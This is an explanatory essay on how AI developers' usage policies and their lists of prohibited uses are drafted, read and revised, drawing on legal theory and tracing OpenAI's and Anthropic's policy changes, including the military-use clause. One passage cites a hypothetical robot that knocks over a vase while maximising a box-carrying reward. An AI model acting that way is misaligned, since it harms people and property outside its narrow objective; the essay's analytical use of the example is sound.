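# How AI Developers Revised Their Lists of Prohibited Uses as New Harms Appeared

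## What a usage policy is and how its list of forbidden uses works

A usage policy, which some developers call an acceptable use policy, is a developer's published set of rules on what customers and users may do with its AI systems. Most of the text is a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud, malware, weapons and the sexual exploitation of children, and developers keep changing that list. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) starts in February 2021, when the company, which later released ChatGPT, clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets and Instagram posts. The latest entry describes a version, effective 20 November 2026, that prohibits intimate content made without consent, sexual or violent roleplay involving minors, and imitating a person's voice or photorealistic image without consent in ways that could be mistaken for authentic. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*,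 which covers the Claude models, makes customers responsible for what their agents do. Agents are AI systems that take actions through tools, browsers or machines as well as producing text. Such additions raise the question of whether a list of forbidden categories can keep up with uses that nobody had in mind when writing it.

Such lists are older than AI. Public libraries have them for their computers, and some have them for 3D printers, with bans on printing untraceable guns and swastikas. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 AI developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Some of these policies are separate documents, while others are part of a company's terms of service or, as with Meta's Llama 2, the licence for a downloadable model.

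### Whom the policy binds

Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. This includes people who use its apps, businesses that build on its models through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), the end users of what those businesses build, and customers who access Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller.

A usage policy published on a web page is not binding by itself, so developers write it into their contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract with the individual user, include the policy. An archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms incorporates the policy by reference, lets Anthropic update it, and requires the business customer to make "reasonable efforts" to hold its own users to it. Anthropic's terms for sales through a reseller also cover both the customer and the customer's users. OpenAI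 uses its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals and its *Business Terms*, which incorporate the usage policies, for companies. The hold is weakest on a business customer's users. Someone chatting with a shop's assistant built on Claude may never have agreed to anything with Anthropic, and the policy then applies to that person mainly through the shop's promise.

Terms of service deal with much more than forbidden uses. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover accounts, fees and the ownership of outputs, and they cap the company's liability at $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever is greater. They add some prohibitions of their own, including one on any conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it or others to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Comparing usage policies alone therefore understates what a developer can object to.

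A model specification sets rules for the model, whereas a usage policy sets rules for users. Klyman, who calls model specifications model behaviour policies, observes that they generally cover more than rules for users do; for example, many developers train their models to be polite but do not block anyone from generating rude text. An automatic filter is a program that checks requests or outputs while the system runs and stops some of them. Filters make mistakes, so Anthropic states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A request that breaks the usage policy is still a violation if the filter misses it. The company decides how to respond to a violation and may warn the user, slow or limit access, or close the account.

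### The parts of a list

One section of Anthropic's current usage policy contains nearly every part that a list of prohibited uses can have. (ConductAtlas, an automated monitor of online terms, gives this version's effective date as 12 November 2026.) The section's category heading is "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems Without Authorization". Below it, the phrase "This includes" introduces eight items, among them writing malware and conducting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails. Some items also give examples. The one on bypassing security controls lists three after "such as", including authentication systems. An exception after the items allows lawful security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test.

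The same section ends with an invitation to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program adjusts the filters applied to a user but doesn't change the prohibition, so it isn't quite an approval requirement. An approval requirement forbids a use until the developer agrees to it. OpenAI has one for national security, law enforcement and intelligence purposes, which it prohibits "without our review and approval".

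The remaining part is the catch-all clause, which lawyers call a residual clause. Its general wording is meant to cover cases that the named items miss. Anthropic's section on illegal activity names drugs, human trafficking and intellectual property, then bans violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. This can have a similar effect in practice, although it gives the company a power and imposes no duty on the user.

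A list of prohibited uses can be open or closed. The items in an open list are examples of a wider prohibition, usually introduced by "this includes" or "such as". Readers take a closed list to be complete, so a use it does not mention is not prohibited. Anthropic introduces every category of its universal prohibitions with "This includes". OpenAI's wording varies. Under "Protect people", it lists twelve items after the words "you cannot use our services for". Under "Empower people", it prohibits manipulation, deception and the exploitation of vulnerabilities in general, "including any use for" four named things. A literal reader would treat the first list as closed and the second as open, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI intends the difference.

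### Closed-world and open-world readings

Computer scientists met the same problem in databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, asked what one may conclude from a missing entry. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a sensible person concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. This conclusion relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that is neither stated in the database nor derivable from it as false. Under the open-world assumption, something missing from the database may be either true or false.

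Reiter's second example shows how much the closed-world and open-world assumptions can differ. A table records which students four teachers, a, b, c and d, each teach. Student B is listed under a and b. If we ask who does not teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d. Under the open-world assumption there is no answer, because the table doesn't record that any teacher does not teach B. Reiter found this second result counterintuitive, but he also noted that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain". Someone unsure whether teacher a also teaches student C can't infer from the blank that a does not.

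A hypothetical usage policy forbids only sending spam, writing malware and forging identity documents. A customer wants to clone a stranger's voice and use it to make phone calls. Nothing in the policy's text implies that voice cloning is forbidden.

- Closed world: if P does not imply F(u), conclude not-F(u). The policy does not forbid voice cloning, and the customer may go ahead.
- Open world: conclude F(u) only if P implies it, and not-F(u) only if P implies that. Here P implies neither. The policy may still forbid voice cloning, and somebody, in practice the developer, has to settle the point on other grounds.

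So the same silence permits the customer's use on one reading and leaves the question open on the other. Now suppose the developer puts a general sentence above the three items: "Users may not deceive people. This includes the following." Calls that use a stolen voice to impersonate the stranger fall under that sentence, so they are forbidden under either assumption. The two assumptions lead to different results only where the whole text, including its general wording, gives no answer. An open list therefore does more than the open-world assumption, because its general wording gives a reason to forbid the use, while the assumption only means that silence doesn't imply permission.

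Logic alone doesn't settle whether the closed-world or open-world assumption suits a usage policy. Imielinski (1999), reviewing *On Closed World Data Bases*, called them "equally reasonable" ways to interpret a database. Like the airline with its flights, a developer has total knowledge of its own prohibitions, since it writes them, so a customer who finds nothing against a planned product has some claim to rely on that. But the developer doesn't know every way its product could be used. Anthropic acknowledges this when it promises to update its policy "as we learn about unanticipated risks". Lawyers have interpreted lists for much longer than database researchers have, and they have their own rules for doing it.

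The closed-world assumption can also work against the customer. Suppose a developer publishes a list of approved uses and forbids any use it has not approved. Let A(u) mean "the developer has approved use u". Voice cloning is not on the list, so the closed-world assumption gives not-A(voice cloning), and the rule against unapproved uses turns this into F(voice cloning). The inference from silence is the same as before, but the result is the opposite because the list that the reader takes as complete is now a list of permissions. OpenAI ran a review of this general kind in its early years, and until October 2022 developers had to wait for it to approve their applications. Its 2026 policy returns to prior approval for operators of platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An approval regime protects against unforeseen harms, but it also delays harmless uses that nobody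 anticipated, and somebody at the company has to review each one.

### Grading what a policy already covered

When a developer amends its list after a new harm becomes public, the old list often already covered the use. Determining whether there was a gap requires checking prior coverage, meaning how far the version in force at the time already prohibited the use. Four grades are enough to describe prior coverage, and Anthropic's past policies include an example of each.

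An older policy may name a use, cover it in general wording, reach it only through a catch-all, or not cover it at all. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) names phishing, so a phishing campaign in late 2023 would have exposed no gap in the list, though it might have exposed one in enforcement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibits producing weapons and "other systems designed to cause harm", which clearly covers biological weapons without naming them. The current version names them. The 2024 text has no item on copyright infringement, but its ban on "any illegal activity" covers it. The current policy also prohibits sustained and needless cruelty toward Anthropic's models, and nothing in the 2024 version, general or specific, covers anything similar.

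No developer uses these grades, which were made for this comparison, and applying them takes judgement. For example, the 2024 text does not name non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. One item prohibits depicting sex acts, but a faked nude may not show one. Another prohibits humiliating individuals, which would cover many faked nudes because they very often humiliate the person shown. "Covered by general wording" seems the best grade, but a strict reader could choose a lower one. The grades are based on the usage policy alone. Counting Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms as well would change the grade for copyright, because those terms prohibit intellectual property infringement by name.

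Amendments also differ in kind, so counting them all as new prohibitions would be misleading. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added some prohibitions and relaxed others. The table sorts amendments into six kinds.

| Kind of amendment | Example |
|---|---|
| New category | In 2025 Anthropic added a section on compromising computers, networks and infrastructure. |
| New example of an old category | In 2024 Anthropic gave power grids and water treatment among its examples of critical infrastructure. The current list adds medical devices. |
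| Move or merger | Anthropic had computer intrusion under abusive or fraudulent content in 2023, and under privacy and identity in 2024. |
| Narrowing | In 2025 Anthropic replaced its ban on all lobbying and campaign content with a ban on deceptive or disruptive uses and on voter targeting. |
| Deletion | The 2023 policy prohibits betting on sports. The 2024 policy has no such item. |
| New approval requirement | From November 2026 OpenAI requires platforms that pass on direct access to its models to obtain its approval first. |

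A single edit can belong to more than one kind. The 2025 computer section was a new category, but the policy had covered part of its subject under other headings since at least 2023. Developers' own labels don't always show which kind an edit is. In 2025 Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement and said the new wording did not change what it allows or prohibits. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* describes the company's 2026 provisions on training rival models, and those on children and teenagers, as clarifications. A clarification may restate an old rule or name some conduct for the first time, and readers can tell which only by comparing the old and new texts.

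Several kinds of evidence help show how well such lists work, but each is incomplete. Legal and logical theory can establish what a list commits its reader to, though not how a developer's staff interpret it in practice. Dated policy texts show what changed and when, but seldom why. Surveys count which developers name which uses, so they reveal more about how policies are written than how they are enforced. Case histories can show that an amendment followed a harm, but the company may have been drafting the amendment before the scandal broke. Tests of deployed systems show what a user can get a model to do, without separating the policy's effect from that of training or filters. Experiments that compare specific rules with general principles come closest to isolating the effect of wording, although their conditions differ from those of real contracts and customers.

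## What legal and logical theory says about lists of forbidden acts

### Why a written rule leaves cases open

Hart (1958), a legal philosopher at Oxford, imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He argued that general words such as "vehicle" have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Human invention keeps adding to the penumbra. An official cannot deduce from the rule whether roller skates are vehicles, so somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

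In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart returned to his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park and called the uncertainty in such rules "open texture". Some of it comes from language, since general words have uncertain borders. But Hart thought rule-makers also have two handicaps that better wording would not cure. They don't know all the facts the future will bring, and so their own aims are partly unsettled. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth the exclusion of cars and buses. They had not thought of electric toy cars, so they had not decided whether quiet was worth more than a child's pleasure in one, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not answer that question.

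Hart observed that rules could settle every case in advance if the world had a limited number of features and we knew them all. Suppose every use of an AI system can be described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is sexual, whether a child appears in it, and whether money changes hands. There are then 1,024 possible kinds of use. A ban on sexual content involving a child fixes two features, so it covers 256 of those kinds, whatever the other eight features are. A fairly short list can therefore cover many kinds of use, and with all the features known, a finite list could cover everything the developer objects to.

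Suppose a new capability adds an eleventh feature, such as whether the system places a phone call itself or only drafts a script for someone to read. The number of kinds of use doubles to 2,048. The existing prohibition now covers 512 of them, half of which the developer never considered when writing it, and the number it doesn't cover grows from 768 to 1,536. The new capability therefore creates uses that aren't on the list, as well as listed uses that the developer might have wanted to treat differently. This is one reason to expect developers to narrow some prohibitions as well as add new ones.

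One way to make rules predictable is to fix the meaning of each general word once and apply it to everything with the chosen features. Hart thought this had a serious drawback, because the rule-maker settles future cases without knowing what they will be. He still thought rules work well for some acts, such as killing, because very few circumstances change our view of a killing and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to state. What counts as due care, however, varies so much with the situation that the law uses a general standard and lets a court apply it afterwards. For matters such as a "fair rate" in an industry, a legislature may set the standard and leave an agency to work out the details.

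Usage policies cover both sorts of subject. Sexual material involving children resembles killing, since developers would permit it in almost no circumstances. Deception is more like carelessness, because the same false message could appear in a scam, a novel or a company's anti-phishing training. If Hart is right, developers should have to revise their rules on deception more often than their rules on sexual material involving children.

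Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a harder case. Some local patriots want to mount a fully working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. Other residents find it ugly and appeal to the rule against vehicles. A truck is clearly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should exclude this one. Schauer (2008) points out that Fuller was objecting to the idea that language by itself fixes a core, and presumably had little quarrel with the penumbra. According to Fuller, a noisy car is an easy case only because we can see that the rule must exclude it, whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there.

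Another of Fuller's examples is a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. dozes off sitting upright. Another man brings a blanket and pillow and settles down for the night, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger, the only one who slept, and fines the other man has been unfaithful to the law. He plainly expects us to say no.

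Usage policies produce both kinds of case. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibits impersonating a human "by presenting results as human-generated". Someone who has Claude write a wedding speech and delivers it as their own does this but, like the dozing passenger, is probably not the intended target. The faked nude that shows no sex act is closer to the man with the blanket, because it falls outside the wording of the item on sex acts but arguably defeats its purpose.

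Fuller seems right about the truck. But a list does little to constrain a developer that can always appeal to purpose, and developers seldom state the purpose of each item. A customer deciding whether to build a product is safer relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Two canons of interpretation and one clause

Courts use rules of thumb, called canons of interpretation, to read lists. One canon, *expressio unius*, holds that mentioning one thing excludes others. If a museum offers half-price tickets to "children, students and pensioners", a forty-year-old nurse pays full price. The canon resembles the closed-world assumption, but a court will drop the inference when the context suggests that the listed items are only examples.

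Under the canon of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), general words that follow a list of specific items cover only similar items. A boarding house rule against "dogs, cats, rabbits and other animals" also covers a ferret, but probably not live oysters that a guest brings home for dinner.

One item in Anthropic's June 2024 policy is a good test of both canons. It forbids customers to use its products to design, make, alter, sell or supply "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems designed to cause harm" to people. Suppose a customer asks Claude to write guidance software for a drone. The item does not mention drones or software.

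Under *expressio unius*, the customer could argue that Anthropic left software out of the prohibition by naming weapons, explosives and dangerous materials. The argument is weak because the item comes under the words "This includes" and ends with "other systems", and both phrases indicate that the prohibition covers more than the things it names.

The customer could make a better argument from another part of the policy. Under law enforcement and surveillance, Anthropic prohibits targeting or tracking a person's location without consent, and gives "battlefield management applications" as an example. The company could evidently name military software when it wanted to, and it did not do so in the weapons item. But the surveillance item is about tracking people, so the omission from the weapons item proves little. The comparison may even hurt the customer, because if the drone follows someone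 without consent, the surveillance item covers the software whatever "weapons" means.

*Ejusdem generis* requires us to find the class to which weapons, explosives and dangerous materials belong. If the class is physical things that injure people directly, "other systems" excludes software, even software that steers a bomb. If it is anything made to hurt people, guidance code for an armed drone is included. The canon gives no rule for choosing between these classes. The wider one seems to fit better, because the item itself gives the common feature ("designed to cause harm") and "system" is an ordinary word for software, though many dangerous materials have harmless purposes. Hart warned that canons can reduce doubt but cannot remove it, because they too use general words that need interpretation, as "kind" does here.

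The canon may be unnecessary for an armed drone, because the drone is itself a weapon and writing its guidance software is part of designing it. Software for a drone that maps a farmer's fields is clearly outside the item. Code that keeps a moving object in the centre of the camera's view and steers towards it is harder to classify. A film crew and a bomb-maker could use the same file, so nobody can tell from the code alone what its author designed it to do. The item is probably best read as covering the bomb-maker but not the film crew, so Anthropic has to find out which of them it is dealing with.

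Guidance software for an armed drone would therefore rate as "covered by general wording" on the scale of prior coverage. But Anthropic's policy lets the company tailor restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, so the answer might differ for a defence ministry. Courts also tend to read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. That would help a private customer, but only in a lawsuit, because Anthropic makes the initial decision when it suspends an account.

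### When naming a harm is worth the cost

Some harms stay under general wording for years because naming them isn't worth the effort. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyzes the choice between specific and general wording in economic terms. A rule, in his sense, has its content set before people act, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when someone judges what a driver did. Rules usually take more work to create, because the author has to investigate and settle the details in advance, but less work to use, because people and officials don't have to work out what a standard requires each time. The case for a rule is therefore stronger when a question comes up often.

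An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to a usage policy. Naming a harm costs the developer 100 once, for research, drafting and legal review, and then 1 for each case. Relying on a general standard, such as a ban on deception, costs 10 once and then 5 for each case, because staff have to argue about whether the use counts as deception. For n cases the totals are:

- naming the harm: 100 + n
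- general standard: 10 + 5n

The two are equal when 4n = 90, so naming is cheaper above 22.5 cases.

| Number of cases | Cost of naming | Cost of the general standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 35 |
| 22 | 122 | 120 |
| 23 | 123 | 125 |
| 100 | 200 | 510 |

A developer that foresees a harm but expects only five cases has no economic reason to name it. If the developer later expects a hundred, naming the harm costs less than half as much as leaving it unnamed. A developer may therefore name a harm late because it has become frequent, even though the old text already covered it.

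The threshold is slightly different for a developer that already has the general standard, because it has spent the 10 and cannot get it back. Spending 100 now to save 4 on every later case is worthwhile if it expects more than 25 of them. Experience probably makes naming easier too, because staff who have handled twenty complaints about cloned voices have a better idea of what exceptions a new item needs. If naming required spending only 40, more than ten further cases would justify it.

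Customers bear some of the costs too. A customer who can't tell whether a ban on deception covers a parody voice may spend money on a lawyer or abandon a harmless product. Such vagueness is a standard objection to catch-all clauses. Kaplow's analysis includes the costs to the people a law governs as well as the costs of making and enforcing it. A developer that considers only its own costs will tend to name harms later than it should under that analysis.

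Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies, a benefit of naming that the table omits. But a named prohibition can cover too much or too little. He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. Turning a general ban on deception into a named ban on voice cloning may not change what is prohibited, but it changes when people learn that the ban covers voice cloning.

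### How outside norms fill the gaps

Economists have a related explanation for why contracts leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, used it to explain why designers fail to specify everything they want from an AI system. It also applies to usage policies, which are also contract terms. Even a contract that looks complete usually leaves something out. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

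The parties to a contract can't imagine every contingency, and drafting terms for those they can imagine takes time and money. They also leave out terms that would be too expensive to verify. Verification is also a problem for rules on sexual images, because a developer often can't check whether the person in a photograph consented.

Some omissions are deliberate. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court with better information to fill the gap later. Anthropic's promise to keep updating its policy is similar to planned renegotiation, except that the customer doesn't get to negotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also mention strategic reasons for leaving out a known contingency. A developer might, for example, leave a misuse off its list to avoid advertising it.

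Incomplete contracts work because the parties rely on norms outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person whose job is to carry boxes across a room. Both earn a reward for each box, and neither reward scheme covers vases. When a vase of water appears in the way, the robot may knock it over, but the person walks around it because she understands that her contract includes an implied term against breaking things. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. The same norms protect her from unreasonable demands, such as having to finish the work after her employer has locked her out.

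Implied terms change the closed-world reading of the hypothetical policy, P, which did not mention voice cloning. If a contract includes them, a reader has to ask whether P and the surrounding norms, N, together imply a prohibition. Someone who clones a stranger's voice to trick a relative into sending money can't plausibly claim that the policy's silence permitted it, because fraud was wrong and illegal long before the developer wrote its list. A customer can therefore treat a list as complete only where outside norms also leave the question open.

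Outside norms help least with uses that are really new. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary their example to show how much depends on context. The boxes may hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or the vase may be sacred to those patients. Companion chatbots, which are designed or used for continuing personal or romantic relationships, raise similar problems. People disagree about whether one should flirt with a lonely adult, and there is no established custom to consult. So implied terms probably work fairly well for familiar wrongs committed by new means, but badly for new kinds of relationship.

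The comparison with ordinary contracts is also imperfect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield assume that the parties to a contract expect a neutral process to fill its gaps, but the developer is the first to fill the gaps in a usage policy, and it has a stake in the result.

### Three explanations of an amendment

A developer that adds a prohibition soon after a harm becomes public may be filling a gap in the old text, as Hart's account of unforeseen cases would suggest. It may be clarifying a prohibition that already applied, as Kaplow's analysis would predict once a harm becomes frequent. Or it may be responding to a new statute or a lawsuit, whatever the old text covered.

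| Explanation | Prior coverage | Earlier enforcement against the use | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | Low: not covered, or covered only by a catch-all | None | After the developer learns of the use |
| Clarifying | High: named or covered by general wording | Yes, under the old wording | After cases become frequent |
| Answering law or lawsuits | High or low | Possible but not required | Follows the statute or suit |

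Suppose Anthropic had added "guidance software for armed drones" to its 2024 weapons item. The old wording would already have largely covered such software, which counts against the idea that the addition filled a gap. If the company had already suspended customers for writing such software, the most natural explanation would be that it was clarifying the rule. If its staff had knowingly allowed the work, customers would have experienced the addition as a new ban, even if a careful reader might have found the ban in the old wording. If the addition had come a month after a statute on drone software and had copied its definitions, the statute would probably be the main cause.

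Real cases will often be less clear. The absence of earlier enforcement is weak evidence of a gap, since the developer may not have detected the use, or may have closed accounts without announcing it. Cases where the developer had already enforced a catch-all clause against the use are also hard to classify. Prior coverage was low but the developer had already acted, so the revision fits neither filling a gap nor clarifying. Timing can mislead when a legislature and a developer both react to the same scandal. Copied legal definitions, or an amendment that takes effect on the same day as the statute, would be better evidence that the law caused the change. More than one explanation can also be true, for instance when a lawsuit draws a developer's attention to a real gap.

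Theory alone cannot show which of these explanations fits any actual amendment, supply real figures for the worked example, or establish whether Anthropic's reviewers would treat code as one of the "other systems". These questions require evidence about particular companies, and the most accessible evidence is the wording of their successive policies.

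## OpenAI's usage policies from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries, nine of them from 2021 and 2022. In those two years the company moved from approving each application to publishing a list of forbidden uses, and it has revised that list roughly once a year since. Most entries are a sentence or two long and don't reproduce the old wording.

### Approving applications one at a time

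In 2021 developers used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 through an API. OpenAI published guidelines on which applications it was likely to accept, but Tingiris (2021) told developers in *Exploring GPT-3* that only OpenAI's review would settle whether they could launch. His sample application, which could answer questions only from a file of prepared answers, was "Almost-always approvable" under the guidelines, and he warned that even this did not guarantee approval.

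OpenAI requested several items in its review form, including a video of up to two minutes for each feature and a description of precautions such as content filters or human reviewers. Each video had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

Some of the guidelines were exact. OpenAI sometimes approved programs that summarised text if the input was no longer than 150 tokens (words or parts of words), or about a paragraph. In a forum thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the limit applied to everything a user typed or to each request sent to the model. After some replies, the developer concluded that a 600-token text might be acceptable if the program split it into four requests. If that was right, the limit did very little, since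 a program could summarise a text of any length in pieces.

Developers couldn't safely infer what OpenAI would allow from other companies' products either. The thread *Content Completer requirements library* contains OpenAI's standard answer to developers who asked why it allowed a similar application but not theirs. The other application might be a legacy approval, for example, or its maker might be a partner helping OpenAI develop the guidelines.

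In November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API and prohibited users from knowingly generating nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It planned to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the system improved.

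Rules on applications could also be too broad. OpenAI's first changelog entry concerned programs that generate tweets, but its App Review guidance also disallowed programs that classify them, with possible exceptions for companies analysing their own brand. In *App review process & terms*, a developer asked whether this ruled out a tool that would check people's posts for harmful content before publication. The tool would generate no text and would probably reduce harm.

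### From approvals to a list

OpenAI phased out its pre-launch review of applications in 2022. In June it reorganised its guidelines by category of application, with requirements for each. In October it let developers launch without waiting for an answer, as long as they had submitted their application and complied with the policies. It called this an "outcomes-based approach" without defining the phrase in the changelog, but probably meant that it would judge an application more by its effects than by its type. In November it stopped requiring developers to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

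After these changes, products that OpenAI had never considered were allowed by default instead of prohibited, so OpenAI had to rely on its list to rule out uses that reviewers had previously screened.

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on applications and content into one policy, which listed fourteen categories of prohibited use. They ranged from narrow ones, such as generating malware, to very broad ones, such as illegal activity and activity with a high risk of economic harm. Four concerned professional or official judgement: legal advice, financial advice, medical diagnosis and treatment, and high-risk government decisions. OpenAI also set conditions for some permitted uses, such as requiring chatbots to disclose that they were AI systems.

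At least one entry was open-ended, although the introduction suggests a closed list. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) quotes the entry on activity with a high risk of physical harm, where OpenAI put the word "including" before examples such as weapons development. Instructions for removing the safety guard from an industrial saw would fall under that entry, although they resemble none of the reported examples. A customer could treat the fourteen headings as complete, but they were so broad that little fell outside them.

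### The military clause and the short rules of January 2024

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI replaced the fourteen entries with four short rules for all users. Users had to comply with the law, not use the service to harm themselves or others, not use its output to harm others, and respect its safeguards. In the copy at launch.bz (2024), each of the first three rules includes a few instances after the words "for example". The fourth rule, in WiredWhite's copy, makes exceptions for testing that OpenAI supports and for some research.

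*OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes two further lists. The one for developers included bans on collecting sensitive identifiers and on taking unauthorised action for a user. The one for the GPT Store, where people share custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, excluded GPTs for romantic companionship.

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, because everyday users could now build GPTs. In a blog post that Army Technology quotes, OpenAI admitted that "We cannot predict all beneficial or abusive uses of our technology". Hart gave much the same reason for using general standards where circumstances vary widely.

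The general rules didn't cover everything on the old list, which had included "military and warfare" as an example of physical harm. OpenAI removed that example and kept "develop or use weapons" as an example of harming others. The changelog entry mentions only clearer wording and guidance for specific services. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the removal went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it two days later.

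Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. He said the policy barred everyone, including militaries, from using the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or breach security. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new policy was meant to allow "the ability to have these discussions". Readability was therefore probably not the only reason for the change.

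Under the old policy, an army could not use ChatGPT to process procurement orders, because OpenAI had named military use as prohibited. Under the new one, the answer depends on whether processing orders harms others, and a reasonable reader could conclude that it doesn't. General wording usually covers more than a list of examples, but here it covered less, because the old example applied to military work whether or not a particular task hurt anyone.

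Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, similarly told The Intercept that she thought the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in a narrow sense. She called it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, of the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with flexibility and compliance with the law, although much of warfare is lawful. She expected inaccurate models to add to civilian casualties. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticised the timing, given the use of AI for targeting in Gaza, and said the vague wording raised questions about enforcement.

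Suchman's reading fits the text well. Khlaaf's prediction about casualties depends on what armies would do with the models, so it can't be judged from the wording alone. It's also unclear how much the old ban had prevented. The Intercept reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots in OpenAI's store suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

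### One policy for every product

In January 2025 OpenAI revised its universal rules "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", which it did not name. The EU's AI Act is a likely candidate, because its first bans took effect four days later. The next version of the policy has several similar bans, including one on inferring people's emotions at work or school.

The version effective on 29 October 2025 replaced the separate lists with a single policy for all products. OpenAI went back to naming many specific uses, which it grouped under protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping minors safe and empowering people. The list under empowering people reads as open, so it could cover uses OpenAI did not name, while the list under protecting people reads as closed.

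Under "Empower people", OpenAI prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It introduces its examples with "including any use for", so the prohibition also covers uses not listed. For example, it forbids using ChatGPT to write affectionate letters that play on an old man's loneliness until he changes his will, even though none of the examples mentions wills.

A video channel might use ChatGPT to design an underwater breath-holding contest for its adult followers. Under "Protect people", OpenAI states that everyone has a right to safety, but this statement comes before the words "you cannot use our services for", and none of the items that follow those words clearly covers the contest. OpenAI does name dangerous challenges in its rules on minors, which suggests that it did not mean to prohibit them for adults. The January 2024 rule against harming yourself or others would probably have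 covered the contest.

A reader who follows Fuller could answer that the contest plainly defeats the purpose of the list, which the sentence about safety states. But that sentence gives a reason for the prohibitions and doesn't itself prohibit anything. OpenAI probably didn't want to permit such contests, and it could still use its reserved right to withhold access. In 2026 OpenAI changed another list from closed to open by putting "such as" before the areas in which high-stakes actions need human review.

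### National security work by approval

By October 2025 OpenAI's policy also addressed military and related uses again, this time by prohibiting use for "national security or intelligence purposes" without the company's review and approval. The 2026 version added law enforcement, so from 20 November 2026 a police force will need OpenAI's agreement to summarise witness statements with ChatGPT. The 2025 policy mentioned law enforcement only as an area where nobody could automate high-stakes decisions without human review.

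OpenAI will judge such requests under its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. The principles don't exclude offensive military operations. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", although systems that automate much of the process get closer scrutiny. A person doesn't have to approve every action a system takes, provided that people decide what kinds of target it may engage, where and for how long.

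The 2026 list still prohibits developing and using weapons, but OpenAI can now grant partners exceptions case by case. In less than three years, OpenAI has gone from banning military use to having a procedure through which it might approve help with targeting. It attributes its change in approach to developments in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment.

OpenAI expects its decisions to accumulate into a body of "case law". Courts usually publish their decisions, but OpenAI promises only to share these precedents "with the company", presumably its staff, and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. Classified work makes some secrecy hard to avoid, but a defence contractor, much like developers in 2021, will not be able to rely on what OpenAI has allowed others to do.

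### Training substitute models

A new section of the 2026 policy deals mainly with distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their outputs to prepare training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers creating training data, ranking another model's answers and filtering data, even if the customer never trains a model. OpenAI also prohibits unauthorised attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the step-by-step working that its models produce and users don't normally see.

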